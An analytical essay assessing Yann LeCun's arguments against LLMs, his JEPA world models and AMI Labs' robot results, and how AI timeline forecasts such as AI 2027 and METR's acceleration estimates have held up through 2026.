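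Other critics had made similar mistakes. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a bigger model passes the test, and critics find a slightly harder one and again say it requires true intelligence. Counting coffee mugs in a photograph is a recent candidate for the next test.

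Still, a model can write a correct sentence about a table without being able to push one. LeCun accepted in 2024 that an LLM could plan a trip from New York to Paris, in as much detail as words can describe, if someone trained it to. He said that words can't describe how to stand up from a chair, and the failure of his table example doesn't affect that claim.

### Words, code and the physical world

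LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do very well in programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported the talk.

A network can predict the next word by giving a probability to each of about 100,000 possibilities. A picture of only 16 by 16 black or white dots has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁷, and no network could list them. There are also 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, but an LLM handles them by predicting one token at a time. Developers have tried this on video by cutting each frame into small squares and treating the squares as words. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that this doesn't work very well.

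LeCun says that he and his colleagues spent about ten years training networks to fill in missing parts of images and video, and that the networks didn't learn useful summaries of them. He blames details that nobody could predict from what came before. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall comes next, but not what the painting on it looks like or how the carpet is woven. His own design, JEPA, is meant to find summaries that leave out such details. He compares these summaries to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts a gas's pressure from its volume and temperature and ignores the position of every molecule.

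The argument fits the evidence quite well, since the best models of 2026 prove famous theorems but still misjudge directions in simple pictures. But "predictable" is a poor description of mathematics. Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof's steps were not easy to guess. Mathematics and programming also differ from the physical world in that they use a limited set of symbols and, as LeCun notes, a computer can run a program or check a proof.

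LeCun has also conceded more over time than his blunt language suggests. In 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs "can't really reason". In a later debate covered by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued that models were solving Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and LeCun replied that they still lacked an understanding of physical reality. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July 2026 he readily said that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams. His remaining claim, that LLMs don't understand physical reality, is narrower and easier to defend. It also gives little reason to expect a delay in the arrival of an Automated Coder, which works almost entirely with symbols.

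### Acting without predicting the result

LeCun often uses the example of driving beside a cliff. A person knows that turning the wheel the wrong way would send the car over the edge, and so never tries it. A simple reinforcement learning system with no model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times before learning not to. In April 2026 he made the same point about agents, saying that almost none can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions is "a very bad way to produce an action" and may be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

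LeCun wants a system to consider several possible actions, predict where each would lead and choose the one that best serves its goal. It should do this using abstract summaries of the situation rather than words. In his view, a pure LLM skips these steps and answers by reflex.

Part of LeCun's argument, as he put it in 2024, was that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. That was right, but a model has an obvious way to spend more computation on a hard question, which is to write more tokens. He told Fridman that many systems would learn to plan their answers within a few years, and expected their design to be "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs. Six months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which still wrote one token at a time. Yet in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of his views from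 late 2025, the complaint had become that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response, which was plainly false by then.

His point about consequences is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra's own description of an ARC-AGI-3 level is a simple world model in words, and reasoning models can write down what they expect to happen before they choose. But most coding agents don't need to predict much, because they can run a program, look at the result and undo the change if it fails. Trial and error works badly when an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting a customer's data or dropping a glass. LeCun's warning therefore applies most strongly to robots and to office agents that are allowed to take irreversible actions.

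### A record of dates

LeCun's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have changed over the years. While he was still at Meta, he said AGI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years (The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI*). ETCentric's *CES* (2025) reported a separate forecast about agents.

| When | What LeCun said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take at least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later |
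| January 2025 | AI agents will be everywhere, but not for 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
| By October 2025 | Human-level AI is possible within 5 to 10 years | By 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Within five years, at best on a good path and not there yet | After early 2031 |

LeCun's estimate of the time until human-level AI fell considerably between 2024 and 2025, then perhaps rose a little. He assumed in the shorter estimate that new architectures would work, so it reflects confidence in his own approach rather than a better opinion of LLMs. His estimates are also imprecise and, taken literally, would allow human-level AI to arrive before agents are common.

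LeCun's forecast about agents already looks too slow, at least for programming. Less than a year after LeCun made it, Karpathy was having agents write most of his code. Agents are not yet everywhere, but it would be surprising if they took until 2035 to get there.

LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that people had been saying for 12 to 15 years that AGI was around the corner, and had been wrong every time. LeCun's own record is better on which methods will work than on what they can't do. In the mid-2000s, his convolutional networks were worse at recognizing images than hand-designed systems, but he kept working on them until larger datasets and faster chips made them more accurate. He also championed self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. LLMs are its greatest success, though he had expected it to work on video first and was surprised by how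 well it worked on text. His confidence that a new approach will matter therefore deserves more weight than his confidence that LLMs can't learn some particular thing.

### The objection to "general"

LeCun says the "G" in AGI is nonsense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is probably the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program.

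Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, rules for producing a yes-or-no answer. But nearly all of those rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. A system that could learn every job people do would be general enough for most purposes.

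Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence and to what Sutskever wants to build. That is a useful change, because many definitions of AGI list what a system can already do. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. They criticize OpenAI's definition for requiring an ever-growing set of tests, but their own has much the same problem.

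In Seoul, LeCun supported his view by saying that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice (he usually says 20), but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison leaves out the 17 years the teenager has spent watching the world, but LeCun's point is that those years supply the background knowledge that machines lack. The example is weaker as an argument against LLMs in particular, since he used it in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to criticize other kinds of machine learning.

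Andrew Gordon Wilson, who studies machine learning at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, replied that current systems beat most people on most problems that can be solved on paper. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this hard to dispute. Even on *Humanity's First Exam*, the best systems got nearly every question right on a single try. Wilson's reply doesn't address LeCun's example of driving, which can't be done on paper. But a great deal of paid work can be, and a company deciding whether to replace its accountants has little reason to care that the same system can't drive.

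## World models and LeCun's company after Meta

LeCun has raised about a billion dollars to build an alternative to LLMs. His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), develops world models that predict an abstract summary of what a camera or other sensor will record next. In the main published test on real robots, an arm using such a model moved one cup or box at a time.

### Why he left Meta

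Meta reorganized its AI work in 2025 to catch up on LLMs and made Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, its chief AI officer. In October it cut about 600 jobs across its AI teams, including some at FAIR, the research lab LeCun had founded. LeCun confirmed on November 18 that he was leaving, as Smith reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025).

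French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* summarizes the reasons LeCun gave in July 2026 for leaving Meta. He said Mark Zuckerberg had backed the world-model project, but in 2025 people who believed that scaling LLMs leads to AGI refocused Meta's AI organization on catching up with its rivals. The bigger problem, he said, was that his plans didn't suit Meta's business. He wants to sell world models to companies that run power plants, factories and drug production, and Meta doesn't serve such customers.

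Other accounts place more emphasis on LeCun's loss of influence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* relays reports that he struggled to get money for basic research and that Meta tightened its control over what researchers could publish. Insiders said he was already considering leaving in mid-2025, after structural changes weakened his team.

LeCun had publicly rejected LLMs since at least 2023 and stayed at Meta, so scientific disagreement alone can't explain when he left. Meta reorganized in 2025, and its new plans left little room for his. But the reorganization would have hurt him much less if he had been willing to work on LLMs. His exit is good evidence that he believes what he says about them, though it doesn't strengthen his arguments. He now also has a financial reason to repeat those arguments, as Constantin pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure',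 warns of AI bubble* (2026).

AMI Labs is headquartered in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health technology company Nabla. In December 2025 they hoped to raise €500 million, or about $586 million. On March 10, 2026, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, or about $4.5 billion after it. Meta planned to be a partner but not an investor.

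### How a JEPA learns

In a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a neural network called an encoder turns an image or video into a list of numbers, which is the abstract summary. A second network, the predictor, predicts one summary from another.

The largest robot experiment uses V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team at Meta described in Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*. During training, a program hides parts of a short video clip. One encoder summarizes the visible parts, and a second encoder summarizes the complete clip. The predictor receives the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the second encoder's summaries of those parts. Training reduces

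L = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖,

where x is the visible video, y is the complete clip, m marks the hidden positions, E and E′ are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. The double bars mean the distance between two lists, which V-JEPA 2 measures by adding up the differences. If the correct summary of a hidden patch is (2, 5) and the predictor gives (3, 3), the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

The predictor doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden patch, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

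### When all the summaries are the same

A JEPA can also get a perfect score without learning anything. If both encoders turn every clip into (0, 0) and the predictor always outputs (0, 0), the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the summaries differ from one another in only a few respects and lose most of the information in the video. LLMs avoid the problem because the text fixes the correct next token, and the network can't change the text to make it easier to predict.

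V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by never training the second encoder directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, so training can't adjust both encoders at once to make the prediction easy. This works in practice, but researchers don't fully understand why. Other methods push the summaries of unrelated images apart, penalize summaries that vary too little, or use a frozen encoder from another project. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

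They replace the safeguards with one extra term in the loss, called SIGReg. Each summary can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. SIGReg picks a random direction and measures how far each point lies along it, which gives one number per image. It then checks how closely those numbers follow a bell curve, and repeats this for many directions. If the encoder has collapsed, every image gives the same number, and the penalty is large. When the numbers follow the same bell curve in every direction, the points must form a round cloud, called an isotropic Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under certain assumptions, that this shape is best when nobody knows which tasks the summaries will be used for.

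They tested LeJEPA on more than 60 network designs. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, a simple classifier given only LeJEPA's summaries got 79% right. An older encoder, DINOv2, scored 86% in Assran and colleagues' tests, but its developers had used about a hundred times as many images, and the classifier was more elaborate. LeJEPA did better than DINOv2 on photographs of galaxies after training directly on such photographs. This is encouraging for AMI Labs, because an industrial customer's sensor readings may look nothing like photographs from the internet.

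Das and Chaudhari (2026) have since challenged the theory in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They show that SIGReg can't reach its target in practice, and that the target conflicts with the other half of LeJEPA's loss. With a looser target, they matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their criticism concerns how to prevent collapse, so it isn't evidence against predicting summaries. If anything, an improvement that large within a year suggests the method is still immature and has easy gains left.

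### Choosing an action

Video alone doesn't teach a model what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and data on how the gripper had moved. The predictor takes a summary of the current camera image and a possible movement, and estimates a summary of the next image.

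To set a task, a person provides a photograph of the result they want, and the encoder summarizes it as z_g. The planning program then generates 800 random movements and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It keeps those whose predicted summaries are closest to z_g, generates 800 more movements similar to them, and does this ten times. In symbols, it looks for the action

a* = argmin ‖P(a, z) − z_g‖,

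where z is the current summary and "argmin" means the action that gives the smallest distance. The robot carries out the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each search involves 8,000 predictions and takes 16 seconds on one graphics card.

The robot compares the consequences of its possible actions before it acts, which LeCun says LLMs cannot do. It needs no reward and no practice at the particular task. Engineers were already using the same basic method to control industrial processes in the 1970s, but they usually wrote the predictive model's equations by hand, while a JEPA learns from raw video.

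LeCun overstates the case when he says these systems are controllable because "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. The planner can only make two summaries similar, and a summary may omit something the user cares about. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) turned a smaller JEPA's predictions back into pictures, which showed the general layout of the scene but not always the exact angle of the gripper. A search through 8,000 predictions is also likely to pick some actions that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them.

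### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings before they fine-tuned it on the same robot dataset that V-JEPA 2-AC used. The table gives the average across the two labs, with ten trials per task in each.

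| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The success rates are uncertain because there were so few trials. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The lead over Octo at placing a cup is too large to be luck, but the lead at holding a box could easily be luck. The robot also did better at picking up and placing a cup than at only grasping one, which looks impossible because placing a cup includes grasping it.

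The extra help people gave in the longer task may explain this. For pick-and-place, the robot received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The program switched to the second photograph after 4 movements and to the third after 10 more, then ended after another 4. The planner looked only one movement ahead, and each movement could shift the gripper at most about 13 centimeters. People had therefore done most of what we would normally call planning. They had also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

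Planning all 18 movements at once would be much harder. If the robot had only ten options at each step, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences. Splitting the task into six stages of three movements, with a goal for each stage, leaves 6 × 10³ = 6,000 sequences to check. But then a person or another model has to choose good intermediate goals.

Errors also build up when the predictor has to use its own predictions as input. Assran and colleagues list this as a limit on long plans, and LeCun raises the same objection to LLMs. To limit this buildup, the robot takes a new picture after every movement, much as a coding agent runs its program to see whether the last change worked.

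V-JEPA 2's training data also complicates LeCun's comparison with children. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as much, but still can't do most of what a four-year-old does with a cup. The comparison is biased against the model, because the clips were short and low in resolution and children also learn by touching things. But it suggests that a lack of video isn't the main obstacle. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by only one point.

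V-JEPA 2 did beat systems built on LLMs at predicting what a person in a cooking video would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, which uses a language model. V-JEPA 2 has about 1 billion weights, compared with PlausiVL's 8 billion. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

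### What followed in 2026

Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, trained LeWorldModel, a much smaller JEPA, directly on camera images and records of actions, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. It has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics card. It makes a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large frozen encoder.

LeWorldModel was tested only in simulation, and the results were mixed. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target, but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It also lost at the easiest task, navigating between two rooms, possibly because such a simple world has too little variety to fill the round cloud that SIGReg requires. Maes and colleagues say its planning is still limited to short horizons.

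They also tested whether it had learned any physics. When an object jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three simulated worlds. A sudden change of color caused a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, because a color change can alter the picture a lot without breaking any law of motion. But a model that can detect impossible events may still be unable to clear a table.

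Other work has tried to fix the weaknesses of the 2025 robot. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, cites studies of planning at several levels and of models that update themselves while they plan. LeCun worked on one such self-updating model with Ying Wang and others at New York University. It is meant to adjust when, for example, an object weighs less than expected, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). That would be a limited form of the continual learning that LLMs lack. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model that can either act directly or search through possible actions first, so the robot might not have to plan every routine movement.

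Uncertainty about the future is harder to handle. A cup at the edge of a table might stay or fall, but an ordinary JEPA predicts a single summary, which may lie somewhere between the two outcomes and match neither. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers had studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

AMI Labs itself has shown less. French Tech Journal reports that the company's robot planner succeeded at 70% of pick-and-place tasks without additional training data. V-JEPA 2-AC averaged about 72% on pick-and-place tasks with a cup and a box in 2025, so the new figure is an advance only if the tasks were harder or people gave the robot less help. The same outlet describes H-JEPA, the company's model for planning at several levels of abstraction. A robot would need this kind of planning to choose its own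 intermediate goals. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) found support for JEPA's training target in May 2026 papers from LeCun's circle, but also evidence that current models remain brittle.

At the end of October, LeCun and Balestriero published a study in which they say a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, Cadot (2026) reported that an enthusiastic AI influencer took this as proof that LeCun had been right. The result would be striking for its efficiency, but a good internal picture is useful only if the system can do something with it. V-JEPA 2 already had good summaries when it failed to grasp the box three times out of four.

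### Models that generate video

Most companies that build world models design them to generate pictures. Shimel (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Runway, World Labs and Meta among the competitors. Meta has kept working on world models without LeCun. Nvidia's Cosmos generates video predicting what will happen next. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, turns a description or an image into a three-dimensional scene that people can explore.

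Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to control the arm in one of their labs. It reached a position in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in that lab, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many possibilities. Each prediction therefore took about 150 times as long (0.3 seconds against 0.002). This supports LeCun's point that drawing every detail wastes computation. But Assran and colleagues had developed the competing model and knew of no earlier use of Cosmos to control a robot, so a specialist might have got better results with it.

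Slow generation also matters less if the robot doesn't plan with the video. A company can generate practice scenes in advance, train a robot in them, and run the robot without the world model. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* argues that cheap and plentiful training data is the main reason world models matter for robotics. According to Emergent's *World Models AI*, companies such as Figure AI, Uber and XPENG already use Cosmos models to develop robots and self-driving vehicles.

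LeCun said in July that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world." These customers apparently find generated worlds useful, so his claim is too broad, although it may hold for a robot that has to predict and act within a second. Nvidia, which makes Cosmos, also invested in AMI Labs, but it can profit from either approach, so its investment is weak evidence of which one will win.

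### Robots built on language models

Robots that use language models are the more important comparison, because LeCun says the LLM approach won't work in the physical world. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which was built on a model trained on text and images. Its developers represented each robot movement as a short string of tokens. The model took a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and produced the tokens for the right movement. Researchers call this type of system a vision-language-action model.

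In April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot of this general kind, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It made many mistakes, but it followed conversational instructions through a long chore, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed photographs of each stage to move one cup. Octo's poor results are therefore weak evidence of how JEPA compares with the best imitation-based robots. However, π0.5 had trained on much more robot data, and LeCun's complaint is that such systems need so many examples.

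At the same July event, LeCun called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. He is probably right if he means networks trained only on text, but then their failures don't count against robots like π0.5, which add images and movements to a language model. Neither his team nor his competitors have published a comparison of world-model robots and language-model robots that uses the same arm, recordings and chores.

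### What robots can do in late 2026

Companies are starting to earn money from robots that learn their skills, mainly in workplaces. Skild AI sells one "brain" for many types of robot. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* reports that the company said in January 2026 its revenue had reached about $30 million within months, from work such as security, delivery, warehousing and factory assembly. Every robot it deploys also sends back training data, which AMI Labs can't yet collect on that scale. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a wave of such startups, including one whose founder had begun to see his own LLM research as a dead end.

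Homes are much harder for robots than warehouses, which can simplify the job by controlling the lighting, shelves and boxes. LeCun said in July 2026 that there were still no domestic robots, and that no machine could do what a ten-year-old, or even a cat, can do. Demonstrations like π0.5's make the claim about domestic robots debatable, but it is fair if he means robots that a family could rely on. A robot that places each object correctly 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of clearing 20 objects from a table without a mistake.

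### The schedule and the forecasts

AMI Labs' leaders have given several dates that don't fit together well. LeBrun expected "the first things we can use in the product" to take about a year (Becher 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*), which would be early 2027. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* collects LeCun's own statements. At the launch he promised to release the first models quickly. In July he told the BBC that the company would refine its model until the end of the year and that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. He has also indicated that there might be no product for about five years.

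The dates could all be right if a few partners get an early version long before the public can buy anything. Nabla, LeBrun's former company, has an exclusive agreement to build healthcare software with AMI's models. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

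FutureSearch expects AMI Labs to release its first public product, model or programming interface in May 2028, with an 80% chance of release between March 2027 and January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best LLMs on a recognized benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, but 15% still seems reasonable, or even a little generous, because AMI Labs would have to release a system and choose to compare it with LLMs, and LeBrun describes the two technologies as complementary.

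### What would test the bet

Commercial success in a factory would be weak evidence of progress toward human-level intelligence. A model that keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature could be worth a lot of money, but older predictive controllers already do this kind of job without being anywhere near that intelligent.

LeCun has named better tests himself. In *World Models*, the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and win mathematics competitions but can't clear the dinner table, clean the house or learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. It would be convincing if a robot trained on tens of hours of robot data could clear tables in new kitchens, given one description of the finished result and no photographs of the stages in between. It would be even more convincing if the success rate kept rising with more video, since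 V-JEPA 2 gained so little from its larger collection.

The bet would look bad if robots built on language models did these chores reliably first, especially if they needed less robot data every year. It would also look worse if AMI Labs' systems still couldn't plan more than a few movements ahead by about 2030, after several years with a billion dollars in funding. A lack of major results in 2027 would be much weaker evidence against it, because LeCun has spoken of waiting five years for a product and a decade for the technology to mature.

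Even complete success would show that a JEPA is enough for the task, but LLMs might still be able to reach the same abilities. To support the claim that LLMs can't reach them, somebody would have to give language-based robots the same data and computing power and find that they stopped improving well short of the JEPA. Success with much less data would still be a good reason to prefer LeCun's method, even if LLMs could eventually catch up.

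The winning system may also combine a world model with a language model, which would make LeCun and his critics each partly right. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. They also suggest that future robots should take their goals in words, because people rarely have a photograph of what they want. A household robot might use an LLM to interpret "clear the table, but leave the candles" and list the steps, and a JEPA to work out how to grip each glass.

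## How the forecasts have fared so far

LeCun's bet on world models could take a decade to settle, and Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until 2035. Forecasters with short timelines made many more claims about 2025 and 2026, so most of the forecasts that can be checked so far, and most of the mistakes, are theirs.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Ten months after the scenario came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared 15 of its numerical predictions with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a pace of about 0.2 on the simplest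 calculation.

They sorted the predictions into categories, averaged within each one and then averaged the categories. Depending on the type of average, events were moving at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, and they settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have made their scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably rejected that method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and they are much less sure what a given amount of it will produce.

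In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving at the end of 2027 and in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

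Progress varied widely between measures, which a single percentage doesn't show. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research were well behind the scenario, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated the speed-up at the start. The pace for time horizons depends on which of the forecasters' curves is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

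In July 2026 the forecasters added a note raising the overall pace to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70 to 90%. Some of that increase may not reflect faster progress, because they had also removed old predictions from the list, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been far off (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The scenario also has China merging its AI projects and racing for chips by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of that.

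### Later dates, then earlier ones

Events moved more slowly than the scenario described, and its authors pushed their dates later. The table gives their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
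|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland attributed his move in July 2025 to corrections in their model and to a METR experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The reversal in April 2026 followed a winter of fast progress in coding agents. It was also partly a change of judgment. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the date up by about six months.

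Other people's forecasts moved the same way. Wiblin recorded a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, but by the time he published it, they were getting shorter again (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin, 2026).

Several news stories claimed that Kokotajlo had moved AGI to 2034. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, repeated this as late as October. The article itself gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a later milestone. In January, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030. The 2034 figure probably came from the project's website, which at first showed results based on Lifland's settings. By October the story was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had shortened his timeline twice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put his median for an Automated Coder at November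 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030.

### The shortening of November 2026

On November 10 the group shortened its forecasts again, this time sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

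The main cause was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the historical rate. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI, which implies that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That would put the speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In the group's August model, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

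One report moved the forecast a long way, but its central number is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. If 1.4 is right and AI still explains 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a multiplier of about 1.3, which would be much less surprising.

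Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler calculations. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgment gives July or September 2027. The rising share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company over the same few months.

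The forecasters' full model gives the earliest date, February 2027, if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. But the model had given such a result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong, and keeping only its fastest runs doesn't fix that. The forecasters looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them hadn't believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress and are now correcting for that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in METR's report, finds the report more alarming. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration",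 which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's single measurement is not enough to determine whether the acceleration will compound.

### Aschenbrenner's 2027

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of Aschenbrenner's essay, rates eight of its predictions as of mid-2026, with three on track, one wrong and four undecided. Investment in AI had exceeded his projections, and effective compute had grown at roughly the rate he assumed. He was wrong that open-source models would fade, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading American systems. The reviewer relied heavily on Claude for the research, and the grades are judgment calls, but the reviewer specified in advance what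 evidence would change each one.

Judgments like these can become outdated quickly. In March, Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) called AI revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the most generous figure was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. If it is fair to combine their revenue, his forecast was about a month off.

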